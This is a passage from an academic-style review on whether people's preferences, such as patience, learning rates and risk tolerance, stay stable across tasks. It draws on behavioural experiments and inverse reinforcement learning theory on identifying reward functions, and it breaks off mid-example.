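Stigler and Becker defend the strongest version of the first premise, that tastes are stable over time and much the same for everyone. In their theory, people want goods only as inputs, which they combine with time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want. Someone who listens to more and more classical music has the same tastes as before, but listening has made her better at appreciating music, so an hour of it now yields more of what she always wanted. Heroin has the opposite effect, because each use makes future euphoria harder to produce. A user whose demand for euphoria is inflexible therefore takes more heroin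 over time while getting less euphoria. Advertising changes what people believe about a product but doesn't change their tastes.

They concede that nobody can prove this directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. An economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste stops looking for causes, whereas one who assumes stable tastes has to find a difference in prices, incomes or skills. But economists can nearly always find such a difference afterwards, so the assumption works better as a guide to research than as a hypothesis to test.

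Stigler and Becker's theory is also hard to reconcile with measuring patience as a taste. In a footnote, they say that consistently stable preferences imply a discount rate of zero. On this view, k isn't a taste, and patient and impatient people differ in their circumstances. There would also be little point in estimating each person's tastes separately. But *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), a field experiment that borrows their title and tests their framework, found considerable differences between people in its measures of risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence. Preference inference needs a more modest premise, that people differ from one another and each person's parameters stay roughly constant.

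The psychologist Slovic (1995) argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often have no preference until someone asks for it, and then put one together using whatever the question makes prominent. His main evidence is the preference reversal, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. In a Las Vegas casino, he and Lichtenstein offered gamblers a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and another with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the riskier one.

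Patience shows the same pattern. In an experiment by Slovic, Tversky and Kahneman, 74% of participants chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years. When they had to name the smallest immediate sum they would accept instead of each payment, 75% asked more for the $2,500. Under the hyperbolic formula, choosing the $1,600 implies a k above 0.0006 per day, while asking more for the $2,500 implies a k below it. More than half of the participants did both, so no single k fits both of their answers. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price in dollars makes people give more weight to the dollar amounts. In line with this, reversals between bets fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

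These effects are robust. The economists Grether and Plott listed thirteen reasons why preference reversals might be irrelevant to economics, designed an experiment to rule out those reasons, and still found reversals. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that preferences can shift while people make a decision and then return to their earlier level, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They conclude that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later decisions.

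Three replies together support a weaker version of the premise. Slovic limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, careers and surgical treatments. Reversals disappeared in some market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, although this may be because the participants learned to construct their answers more consistently. The experiments by Simon and colleagues imply that preferences have a baseline to return to.

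The decomposition suggests another reply. A reversal shows that two tasks, choosing and pricing, give different values of k, but not that the difference varies from person to person. If naming a price lowered everyone's k by the same factor, the more patient people would still rank as more patient in both tasks, and g would be unaffected. How far people keep their rank from task to task has to be measured, and it may well differ between patience, risk tolerance and other parameters.

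Construction would still be a problem for adaptive designs in particular. If earlier questions affect how a person constructs her later answers, an algorithm that picks the questions helps shape the preference it is used to measure, and does so differently for each participant.

### The inner rational agent

It seems obvious that behaviour depends on both preferences and the setting. Many behavioural economists want to remove the distortions that psychology introduces and recover a person's true preferences, meaning what she would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. This is called preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that it presupposes an inner rational agent, trapped in a psychological shell, whose reasoning always produces consistent preferences, and they see no psychological evidence for such an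 agent.

They support this with a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is nearer the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe without his limits of attention, knowledge, reasoning and self-control, but with the same feelings. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to rank them, because there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. If there isn't, he will still feel drawn to the item at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So removing every error from Joe's thinking may leave his choice just as dependent on the order of the items. If rationality required a ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and there is no reason to think that Joe already has that ranking.

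Real data raise the same difficulty. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had been given a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. The two figures are inconsistent, but the data don't show whether the owners' figure was too high or the choosers' too low.

*On the Econ within* (Hausman, 2016) questions the charge that purified preferences lack a psychological basis. Hausman thinks we can work out what someone would prefer without supposing that there is a rational agent inside her. If a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each one, her own attitudes favour the fruit. We could then define her purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were made consistent with as few changes as possible. This works for the sugar binges but perhaps not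 for the mug, where raising one valuation and lowering the other are equally small changes.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When several energy companies sell an identical product and a customer picks a tariff that costs her more, it is reasonable to say she wanted the cheaper one. The ranking comes from the prices and doesn't depend on anyone's view of her psychology.

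The three-part decomposition can avoid most of this objection if researchers treat it only as a statistical description. In that description, g is what a person's behaviour in different tasks has in common, and g need not be more rational than s or more truly hers. If she procrastinates in every task, that habit would be part of g even though she might wish to be rid of it, and her impatience with food might be part of s even if she fully endorses it. The objection applies again if a system treats g as what she really wants and s as noise to remove, because that requires a judgement about which regularities to respect, which researchers can't get from the decomposition.

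### How many settings are enough

Amin and colleagues prove the third premise for a single setting by showing that infinitely many general reward functions fit whatever a person does in one task. They also prove that a system can find the general part of the reward with few demonstrations if it can set the tasks itself.

A different criticism is that no number of settings would be enough. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, an essay on inferring values, imagines a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet by Bob. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may be in love with him and expect to lose. Her behaviour elsewhere, such as how she responds when he flirts with her or what she tells her closest friends, would not settle the matter, because one can describe an agent who loves Bob but acts in every situation exactly as a money-lover would. People dismiss this possibility because they share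 assumptions about how humans act on their desires. The essay concludes that the problem is impossible in theory but manageable in practice, because an AI system could learn those assumptions from people. One commenter objected that learning them is no easier than learning the preferences themselves, and the author agreed, though he did not think either task was impossible.

The proof by Amin and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the person acts optimally in every task. Varying the setting can therefore separate g from s only when combined with an assumption about how people act on what they want.

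### What a new setting requires

Sometimes a system can act well without knowing the fixed part. If tomorrow's task is identical to today's, it only has to copy what the person did. Amin and colleagues also consider a system that faces tasks it did not choose and receives a demonstration each time it makes a serious error. They prove a limit on the total number of such errors, even though the system may never identify the person's general reward function. This weakens the fourth premise, but mostly where errors do little harm. A system that arranges medical treatment could harm a patient if it had to learn their tolerance of risk from its errors.

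In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton (2024) reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that preferences fail to capture much of what people value, and that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected would agree on. We expect doctors and lawyers, for example, to meet professional standards and not just satisfy their clients' wishes. But those standards usually include finding out what the client wants, so an assistant held to similar ones would still have to infer preferences, though only within limits that others have set.

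Even where preferences are the right target, the fixed part, g, may not be enough. The woman's preferences in a new setting are g plus an s that nobody has observed yet. Without further information, the best guess for that s is zero, which will be poor for any parameter that varies a lot between settings. If her impatience with food is a real preference, a system that has only observed her choices about money will order the wrong dinner, however precisely it has estimated g. It would do better to start from g and ask her a few questions about food.

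## Do estimates from one task describe the same person in another?

Researchers give the same people several tasks, estimate the same parameter in each, and compare the results to find out how much of the variation between people is general (g) and how much is specific to one task (s).

Estimates from two tasks can agree in value, or only in how they rank people. A system can correct for a shift that everyone shares, such as the steeper discounting of food, but not for changes in how people rank.

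### The same people in three learning tasks

Eckstein, Master and colleagues made this comparison for learning in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022). Their 291 participants, aged 8 to 30, played three games in a single visit of one to two hours.

In the butterfly game, the player learns which of two flowers each of four butterflies prefers. In the box game, she looks for gold coins in two boxes. Only one box can contain a coin at any given time, and the boxes occasionally swap roles without warning. In the key game, she learns which of three keys goes with each picture, in sets of two to five pictures.

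The main parameter in all three is the learning rate, α, which governs how far a player revises the value she expects from an option after each result:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Suppose a player expects 0.5 points from a flower and then wins one point. If her learning rate, α, is 0.1, her expectation rises to 0.55, and if α is 0.8, it rises to 0.9. When people learn what the options are worth by trying them, a choice model needs a learning rate as well as their preferences, and an error in that rate distorts the estimate of what they want. The models can have separate rates for rewarded and unrewarded choices. Two of them also include forgetting, which moves the learned values back towards a neutral starting point. In the butterfly and box games, the logistic rule then converts the expected values into choice probabilities, with 1/β as the measure of choice noise.

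For each game, the researchers compared many models and kept the one that fitted best. They also checked that it could reproduce the players' behaviour and that their fitting procedure recovered known parameters from simulated data. The table describes the games and gives the average estimates for the 247 people with usable data from all three.

| | Butterflies | Boxes | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice pays | 70% of the time | 75% of the time | Always |
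| Wrong choice pays | 30% of the time | Never | Never |
| Correct choice changes | No | Yes | No |
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate after no reward | 0 (set by the model) | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Choice noise | 0.095 | 0.33 | 0.025 (different scale) |
| Forgetting | 0.056 | Not in the model | 0.19 |

When the same people played both games in one visit, their average learning rate after a reward was eleven times as high in the box game as in the key game. The standard deviation between people within a game was only 0.09 to 0.18, so you would predict someone's estimated learning rate better from which game she was playing than from who she was.

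Much of this difference makes sense as a response to the games. When the boxes can swap at any moment, old results soon go out of date, so a good player should give the latest one a lot of weight. The figure for the key game is also low partly because its model includes a separate working memory, which stores a correct answer after a single success but soon forgets it. People weren't slow to learn the keys, but the learning rate of 0.07 applies only to the slower learning that happens alongside this memory. The parameter therefore describes a different part of the player's behaviour in each model, even though it has the same name.

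Eckstein and colleagues compared ranks by predicting each person's parameter in one game from the same parameter in another, controlling for age. The coefficients can be read roughly as correlations.

| | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and keys | Boxes and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice noise | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning rate after no reward | – | – | −0.12 |
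| Forgetting | – | 0.10 | – |

Only four of the coefficients are statistically significant. They compare the butterfly game with each of the other two tasks on choice noise and on the learning rate after a reward. Even the largest, 0.28, means that choice noise in one game accounts for only about 8% of the variance in the other. The butterfly game has more in common with each of the other two tasks than they have with each other, so estimates from similar tasks may well agree better, but three tasks are too few to establish that.

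Eckstein and colleagues say in their abstract that learning rates and forgetting showed no evidence of generalising. That is fair for forgetting and for the learning rate after no reward, but too strong for the learning rate after a reward, which generalised about as well as choice noise in the comparison of butterflies and keys.

The learning rate after no reward is the most instructive example of an estimate that doesn't carry over between tasks, because it even changed with age in different directions. It rose from childhood into adulthood in the key game, but in the box game it fell until around age 13 to 15 and then rose again. An unrewarded key is certainly wrong, so a player should react strongly to it. An empty box is weaker evidence, because the correct box is empty a quarter of the time. Getting better at both games therefore means raising the rate in one and lowering it in the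 other. Some people may be generally better at adapting how they learn to the task, but none of the three models has a parameter for that ability.

When choice noise does carry over between tasks, it is also unclear what it reflects. Eckstein and colleagues used 39 measures of behaviour and 15 model parameters to find the main dimensions along which their participants differed. The largest dimension explained 25% of the variance and separated people who were accurate, quick and rarely missed a turn from people who weren't. Choice noise was associated with poor performance in all three games, so the part of it that carries over may be how attentive someone is. Knowing this would help to interpret a person's choices, but it would be a nuisance parameter for anyone trying to infer what that person wants.

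### How much agreement was possible

Weak agreement between tasks might only reflect poor estimates. With 120 choices per game in two of the games, and parameters that can partly stand in for one another, even a person with identical parameters throughout would get somewhat different estimates. Eckstein and colleagues therefore worked out how much agreement their method could have detected:

1. They created simulated participants who used the same parameters in every game.
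2. They fitted the models to the simulated choices exactly as they had for people.
3. They correlated the estimates between games, which gave a ceiling for each parameter and pair of games.
4. They tested whether the human correlations fell below this ceiling, allowing for sampling error.

In the simulated data, every parameter in one game predicted the same parameter in the others. The human correlations were significantly below the ceiling in all but two comparisons, so estimation noise can't explain all of the disagreement. The exceptions were the learning rate after a reward, between the butterfly and box games, and choice noise, between the butterfly and key games.

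These exceptions are weaker evidence of a general trait than they sound. The regression coefficients for people in those two comparisons were only 0.13 and 0.19. If these were statistically indistinguishable from perfect agreement, the coefficient expected under perfect agreement was probably low or imprecisely estimated, so the experiment could not have revealed much more agreement even if it existed.

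The ceiling also comes from simulated participants, who never got bored and always followed the model, so a realistic ceiling for people would be lower. Everyone played the games in the same order, beginning with about 25 minutes of the key game, so people who tire quickly may have dropped in rank by the end. Eckstein and colleagues accept that errors in their models could account for some of the disagreement. They argue that other studies use the same kinds of model and have the same problems, so their own results are a realistic guide to how well current estimates carry over. That argument seems right for anyone who plans to use such estimates, but it leaves open whether a better model would reveal something in a person's learning that stays the same across games.

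Some research already depends on estimates carrying over from one task to another. Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, combined 27 studies of 3,085 people that had used different tasks and models. They used each participant's published parameters to simulate the choices that person would have made on five new tasks, then fitted a common set of models to those choices. The patients appeared to learn slightly more from punishments than controls did, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Pooling the published punishment learning rates directly had shown no clear difference.

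Their simulation assumes that people would not adjust their strategy to the new tasks. If real patients adjust their learning rates from game to game, as Eckstein's participants seem to have done, the simulated choices may differ greatly from their real ones. The result could still be a fair summary of how patients behaved in the original tasks.

### When a better design gives a different answer

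The three games differed in many ways. Valentin and colleagues used a single game and varied only how often its options gave a reward, which makes the effect of the design easier to see. They randomly assigned 326 people to optimised or ordinary versions of their three-option bandit task. They used the first two of each person's five blocks to identify the person's strategy, and the other three to estimate its parameters.

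The researchers considered three strategies:

- In the win-stay model, a person tends to repeat a choice that paid. Otherwise she picks each option with a probability that matches her belief that it is the best.
- In the sticky model, she usually takes the option with the best record and sometimes explores at random, but she also has a tendency to repeat her last choice or to avoid it.
- In the hidden-state model, she moves between a state of exploring and a state of exploiting what she knows, partly in response to the rewards she gets.

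For the ordinary versions, the researchers drew the options' chances of paying at random from a distribution centred on 50%, as in an earlier study of 451 people. The computer chose much more extreme probabilities to tell the strategies apart. For the three options, these were about [0, 0, 0.6] in one block and [1, 1, 0] in the other.

The second of these is easy, since anyone can find an option that always pays within a few tries, but it isolates what people do when two options are equally good. Someone who keeps alternating between the two options that always pay is avoiding her last choice, and the reason can't be that it failed to pay. When payments are random, the same alternation could be a reaction to bad luck.

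The optimised designs worked by the usual measure, in that they tended to produce sharper posteriors for both a person's strategy and its parameters. They also separated the parameters better, so an error in one was less likely to cause an error in another. However, the two groups seemed to contain different kinds of people.

| Best-fitting model | Optimised designs | Ordinary designs |
|---|---|---|
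| Win-stay | 62 | 57 |
| Sticky | 75 | 22 |
| Hidden-state | 29 | 81 |

The sticky model fitted best for 45% of participants under the optimised designs and 14% under the ordinary ones. This difference is far too large to attribute to chance in the random assignment (χ²(2) = 53.66).

Participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the groups should have contained much the same mixture of people. For the totals to differ this much, at least a third of participants would have received a different label under the other kind of design. The true figure could be a good deal higher, because people who swap categories in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The experiment doesn't show that any particular person changed category, because no one took part in both versions.

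One explanation is that people change their strategy to suit the design of the task. If one option always gives a reward, there is nothing to explore, so a person may settle into simple habits that she would drop if the rewards were erratic. This would fit the learning rates in the butterfly, box and key games.

The other explanation is that people behave in much the same way in both versions, but the ordinary designs misclassify them. When Valentin and colleagues simulated participants with known strategies, the optimised designs identified the right strategy considerably more often than the ordinary ones. The hidden-state model can also fit sticky behaviour, since a long run of the same choice looks like a period of exploiting. Nearly all of the shift was between these two models, while the share of win-stay participants hardly changed, which may support this explanation.

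Valentin and colleagues suggest both explanations without deciding between them. They say that earlier findings in favour of a win-stay strategy need reinterpreting, which implies that the results from the optimised designs are closer to the truth. They also suggest that people's strategies may depend on how reliable the rewards are, in which case the earlier findings could be correct for the designs that produced them. The sharper posteriors don't show which explanation is right, because they were calculated on the assumption that one of the three models is correct.

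A first check needs no new participants. The simulations show how often each design leads to one strategy being misclassified as another. A researcher could take the mixture of strategies found under the optimised designs, correct it for those designs' errors, and then apply the errors of the ordinary designs. If the result is close to 57, 22 and 81, misclassification alone would be enough to explain the shift. If it is far off, people probably behaved differently, or all three models are wrong.

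A decisive study would give the same people both kinds of design, in random order and on separate days, with at least two sessions of each. The researchers would label each participant once from an ordinary session and once from an optimised one, then use each label to predict that person's choices in the held-out sessions. If people change strategy between designs, the label from an ordinary session should better predict choices in another ordinary session. If ordinary designs misclassify people, the label from the optimised session should predict better even in ordinary sessions. Repeating each design would also show how often the same design gives someone two different labels. Using separate days would make participants who discover an option that always pays less likely to look for one in the next session.

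Which explanation is right matters to anyone who optimises an experiment to learn about people in general. If ordinary designs misclassify people, the optimised design is a better instrument. If people change strategy, the optimised design has measured very precisely how they behave in one environment. The computer picked that environment because behaviour there is easy to interpret, and it may be unusual. Valentin and colleagues point out that a parameter whose estimate differs between two designs probably doesn't describe a stable trait. They suggest either adding a higher-level model of when people use which strategy or restricting the claim to one kind of environment. The higher-level model is more ambitious, but only it would help predict behaviour in a new environment.

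### Risk preference across 39 measures

Learning rates and strategies are supposed to help people get what they want, so perhaps we should expect them to vary with the task. Risk tolerance is closer to a preference. Financial firms measure it to recommend investments, and economists treat it as a basic fact about a person.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) made the largest comparison of measures on the same people, in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They tested 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin for a day each, and 109 of them again six months later. Of the 39 measures, nine came from behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a virtual balloon that may burst. Most of these tasks had real money at stake. Another 22 measures came from questionnaires about attitudes to risk, and the remaining eight recorded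 how often people smoked, drank, gambled or did other risky things.

| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Behavioural tasks with each other | 0.08 |
| Attitude questionnaires with each other | 0.20 |
| Reports of risky activities with each other | 0.18 |
| Attitudes with behavioural tasks | 0.06 |
| Attitudes with risky activities | 0.13 |
| Behavioural tasks with risky activities | 0.03 |

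These figures control for age, sex and study centre. The researchers also ranked everyone on each behavioural task and averaged each person's ranks. The spread of these averages was almost what random rankings would have produced.

*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) used part of the same data to compare six of the behavioural methods. The correlations between them ranged from 0.06 to 0.34. The highest was between two methods that both present lists of lotteries, so again the more similar tasks agreed better. Pedroni and colleagues also classed each person as risk-averse or risk-seeking on each method. No participants were classed as risk-seeking on the balloon task, but 79% were on a card game. About half the participants fell in the same class on at least five of the six methods, but shuffling the participants at random within each method, which preserves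 those percentages, produced nearly the same amount of consistency.

A more elaborate choice model didn't make the methods agree. For three of the methods, the researchers estimated the parameters of prospect theory, which describes separately how people value outcomes, weigh probabilities and react to losses. A person's parameters in one method were almost unrelated to their parameters in another. The typical participant weighted losses 1.4 to 1.6 times as heavily as gains in two of the methods, but less than half as heavily as gains in the card game. Only 17% of participants had the same best-fitting theory in all three methods. Pedroni and colleagues conclude that people may construct their risk preferences when someone measures them, much as Slovic argued.

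People's risk tolerance can rank differently in two tasks even when their preferences stay the same, because the questions differ. Suppose someone who answers carefully would take the risky option in 5 of 20 questions in one task, and in 15 of 20 in another with more generous lotteries. Someone with the same preferences who answers at random would take it about 10 times in each. Judged by the number of risky choices, the random answerer would look more risk-tolerant than the careful one in the first task and less so in the second. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. The correlation between cognitive ability and risk tolerance varied widely across behavioural methods, averaging zero, and they traced the differences to how the methods set up the choices. In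 self-reports, the correlation was small but consistently positive.

The questionnaire results support the idea of a general risk preference. Frey and colleagues fitted a statistical model with one general factor, which can influence every measure, and seven narrower ones for areas such as health, investment and traffic. They found a general factor of risk preference, mainly in the attitude questionnaires, and it extended to reports of real activities such as smoking. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which uses the same factors, the general factor accounted for 61% of the explained variance, and people's scores on it correlated 0.85 with their scores six months later.

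This result will surprise anyone who thinks choices with real money are the best evidence of what people want. It doesn't prove that questionnaires measure the right thing. The attitude and activity questions are both self-reports, so their answers will agree to some extent if some people like to describe themselves as daring. A self-image can also last for six months, so the factor's stability doesn't rule out this explanation. But the questionnaires ask people to sum up their behaviour over many situations, whereas a lottery task records behaviour in only one. If most of what a task measures is specific to that task, a rough summary of many situations could easily be a better measure of g than the task.

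### Do unreliable measures hide real agreement?

Defenders of behavioural tasks can attribute weak correlations between them to noise, since two noisy measures of the same trait will correlate weakly even if the trait is perfectly general. There is good evidence that the tasks are noisy. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, analysed 358 measures of risk preference in 57 samples with a total of 579,114 respondents. Behavioural measures were considerably less stable over time than self-reports of attitudes or activities, and even less stable than measures of people's moods and emotions. Agreement between different measures was also low, and stability depended on people's age and the area of life.

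The size of the effect follows from a standard formula for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by measurement error:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that is not measurement error. Researchers usually estimate it by giving the same people the same measure twice and correlating the results. If two tasks have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and the traits they measure correlate at 0.8, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √0.3, or about 0.44. A researcher who ignored measurement error would conclude that the tasks share 19% of their variance, when the traits share 64%.

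Measurement error can lower the correlations between tasks, but it can't explain figures as low as those for risk. If every behavioural task had a reliability of 0.5, the average correlation of 0.08 would correspond to a true correlation of only 0.16. Reliabilities would have to be about 0.1 to reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.08, and people's scores on such a task would barely correlate with their scores when they repeated it. Pedroni and colleagues corrected their correlations for measurement error and found much the same results.

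The formula also requires the right kind of reliability. If people repeat a task an hour later, their mood that day affects both results and counts as part of what the task measures. If they repeat it after six months, changes in mood count as error, and so do real changes in their preferences. A low correlation between the two attempts therefore leads to a larger correction, which can make two tasks appear to measure the same trait when people have simply changed. The formula also assumes that errors in the two tasks are independent, but someone who is tired or bored during a single visit will probably be so in every task, which can raise the observed correlation.

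Noise affects how we should interpret the general factor of risk preference. Averaging many measures cancels the error in each of them, along with whatever is specific to each. By the standard formula for pooled measures, 22 questionnaires that correlate at 0.20 give an average with a reliability of about 0.85. With 22 behavioural tasks that correlate at 0.08, the reliability would still be about 0.66. The general factor is therefore more stable than single tasks partly because it combines many measures. Combining enough behavioural tasks might also reveal a general preference, though few participants would complete that many.

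The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the benefit of measuring a single task more precisely. For discounting, the average correlation of 0.35 between money and other outcomes, with reliabilities of 0.8, implies that about 35% of the variance in a typical task is general, 45% is specific to the task and 20% is error. This assumes that these shares are the same for every task and that people's task-specific behaviour in one task is unrelated to that in another. A person's estimate from the money task would then correlate at 0.39 with her true discounting of another outcome. Asking her an unlimited number of perfectly chosen questions about money would remove the error and raise the correlation to 0.44. Averaging her estimates from four different tasks instead, each no more precise than the original, would raise it to 0.55.

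## What varying the task reveals about a reward function

A learner can do better by fitting one reward function to a person's behaviour in several tasks than by averaging separate estimates from each. Averaging treats the tasks as interchangeable, but one task can reveal exactly what the others leave open. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have worked out how many tasks a learner needs and which ones to choose, assuming that part of what the person wants stays the same throughout.

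### Why one task is not enough

The woman in the grid walks eight squares to avoid two squares of mud, which shows that her reward for a square of mud is below −4. If she always takes the best route, every value between −4 and −100 predicts this detour equally well, and watching her repeat it doesn't narrow the range. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that this problem is general, because many reward functions make the same policy optimal. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

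Ng and Russell proposed choosing among the candidates by maximum margin. Rawat and Rust explain that this requires the observed behaviour to beat every alternative by a margin. Making that margin as wide as possible would give mud a value of −100, the lowest the prior allows. This gives a single answer, but her walk gives no reason to think she hates mud that much.

Choice noise provides some extra information, since people err less often when more is at stake. But even a complete record of how often she takes each action in each state would leave a lot open. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a formula that gives every reward function compatible with such a record:

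r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, λ is the amount of choice noise, γ is the discount factor, and T gives the probability of each next state s′. The observer can choose any number for v in each state, and the resulting reward function reproduces her behaviour exactly. In a grid of 36 squares, the observer can choose 36 numbers freely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same result, that behaviour in one environment fixes the reward only up to a potential, which is an arbitrary number attached to each state.

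For example, we could take a reward function that fits her walks, add 5 to every action that leads onto a footbridge and subtract 5 from every action that leads off it. Ignoring discounting, the two changes cancel whenever she crosses, so the new function fits equally well. But the changes are tied to particular actions on particular squares. If someone moves the bridge, turning left at the old junction still earns her 5, and she no longer loses it by stepping off the bridge. The new function therefore predicts that she will go out of her way to turn left there.

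### What no task can reveal

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and colleagues split a person's reward into a known task reward, R, and an unknown general part, θ. A task consists of an environment and an R, and the person maximises θ + R. Amin and colleagues call two versions of θ behaviourally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every possible task, and prove that this happens exactly when the two versions differ by the same constant in every state.

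Adding a constant to θ makes no difference because she is always in some state, so every policy collects it equally. To prove the converse, suppose that θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, and set R to −θ′. Someone with θ′ gets a total reward of zero everywhere and doesn't care what she does. Someone with θ gets more in one state, j, than in another, i. If she starts in i and can either stay there or move to j for good, staying is a mistake for her but not for someone with θ′, so this task distinguishes θ from θ′.

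The task reward also fixes the scale on which rewards are measured. Without it, doubling every reward would leave the optimal policy unchanged in every environment, so an observer could never tell a strong preference from a weak one.

The constant can matter, though, if her actions affect how long the task lasts. In the grid, each ordinary square has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal ends the walk. Adding 2 to every square would make that reward +1, and without discounting she would do best to wander for ever. The proof avoids this by treating a finished walk as one more state, which also gets the constant, so the process never stops.

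### A learner that chooses the tasks

Amin and colleagues prove that a learner that can set any task can find θ to within ε in every state after about log(1/ε) demonstrations. They assume θ lies between −1 and 1, and fix it at 0 in one reference state to remove the free constant.

The proof uses a simple environment in which the person, in every state except the reference state, can either stay for good or move to the reference state for good. The learner changes only the task reward, R. The person stays if θ + R is positive and leaves if it is negative, so her choice reveals whether θ is above or below −R. The learner halves the range of possible θ values each time by setting −R to the middle of that range.

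Suppose the state is a garden and the reference state is her home. An hour in the garden is worth 37p more to her than an hour at home, so θ = 0.37. The task reward is an hourly entrance fee, counted as negative.

| Task reward R | θ + R | What she does | Range left for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | Stays | 0 to 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.13 | Leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| −0.25 | 0.12 | Stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| −0.375 | −0.005 | Leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |

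After ten such choices, the middle of the range is within a tenth of a penny of the true value. If the learner starts with a uniform prior, each choice yields the maximum of 1 bit.

The learner can run this search in every state at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't depend on the number of states. The amount of data needed still does, because each demonstration shows what the person would do from every starting state. With ten thousand states, that means ten thousand choices per demonstration.

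### Tasks the learner did not choose

A system that assists someone usually can't choose which tasks she faces. Amin and colleagues model this with tasks that are chosen for the learner, possibly by an adversary. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of hers by more than ε, this counts as a mistake, and she demonstrates what she would have done.

The learner may never identify θ, because nature might repeat one task for ever. But with d unknown reward parameters, Amin and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is at most of order d² log(d/ε), using the ellipsoid method from linear programming:

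1. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that is certain to contain θ.
2. In each new task, it acts as if θ were at the centre.
3. After a mistake, it compares the two policies. Hers is better under the true θ, but no better under the centre, so θ must lie on one particular side of a plane through the centre.
4. It discards the other half and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around what remains.

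With three parameters, such as the rewards for mud, water and lava, every mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least 12%. The learner never discards values within ε/2 of the true θ, so the shrinking has to stop, and the mistakes stop with it. The proof gives an explicit limit:

number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

For three parameters and ε = 0.1, this comes to 101 mistakes. For thirty parameters it is about 10,000, which is too many to reassure the person affected, although the limit describes the worst case.

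The number of mistakes must grow with d. Nature can test one parameter at a time and set R so that the learner's best guess is no better than a coin toss. In each pass through the d parameters, the learner gets about half the guesses wrong, and each answer halves the uncertainty about one parameter. Repeating these passes forces at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes, so the two bounds differ by roughly a factor of d.

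The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them or how bad they are. A system could satisfy someone for years and then fail badly on her first unusual task. She also has to notice the failure. Amin and colleagues suggest that a policy shouldn't count as a mistake if she doesn't realise it is worse than her own. That seems fair for parking a car, but less so for a pension plan whose faults appear after twenty years.

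A version of the method lets the person demonstrate a single sequence of actions instead of a complete policy. She has to start from the state where the learner went wrong, because a demonstration that starts elsewhere might never reach it. The learner collects a batch of these demonstrations before each update, which multiplies the bound by roughly 1/ε², or 100 when ε = 0.1.

### If the general reward moves with the task

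These theorems assume that the person acts optimally, that the learner knows the task reward, and that θ stays put when the task changes.

The search in the garden never reopens a range it has ruled out, so it can't recover from a wrong choice. The effect on the estimate tends to be small if her errors follow the logistic rule. With β = 10 per pound, there is a 21% chance that she wrongly stays when the fee is 50p, after which the search settles on 0.5 instead of 0.37. The chance that she leaves when the garden is free, which would be much more misleading, is only about 2%. Careless slips are more dangerous because they are equally likely at any fee. A learner can guard against both kinds of error by keeping a posterior over θ instead of ruling out ranges, and by repeating questions, though repetition doesn't help with errors that always go in the same direction.

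A general reward is harder to detect if it changes with the task. Suppose that having to pay makes her enjoy the garden less, so that each pound of the fee reduces the value of an hour there by 50p. With no fee, an hour there is still worth 37p.

| Task reward R | θ at this fee | θ + R | What she does | Range left for θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | Stays | 0 to 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.12 | −0.38 | Leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
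| −0.25 | 0.245 | −0.005 | Leaves | 0 to 0.25 |
| −0.125 | 0.3075 | 0.1825 | Stays | 0.125 to 0.25 |

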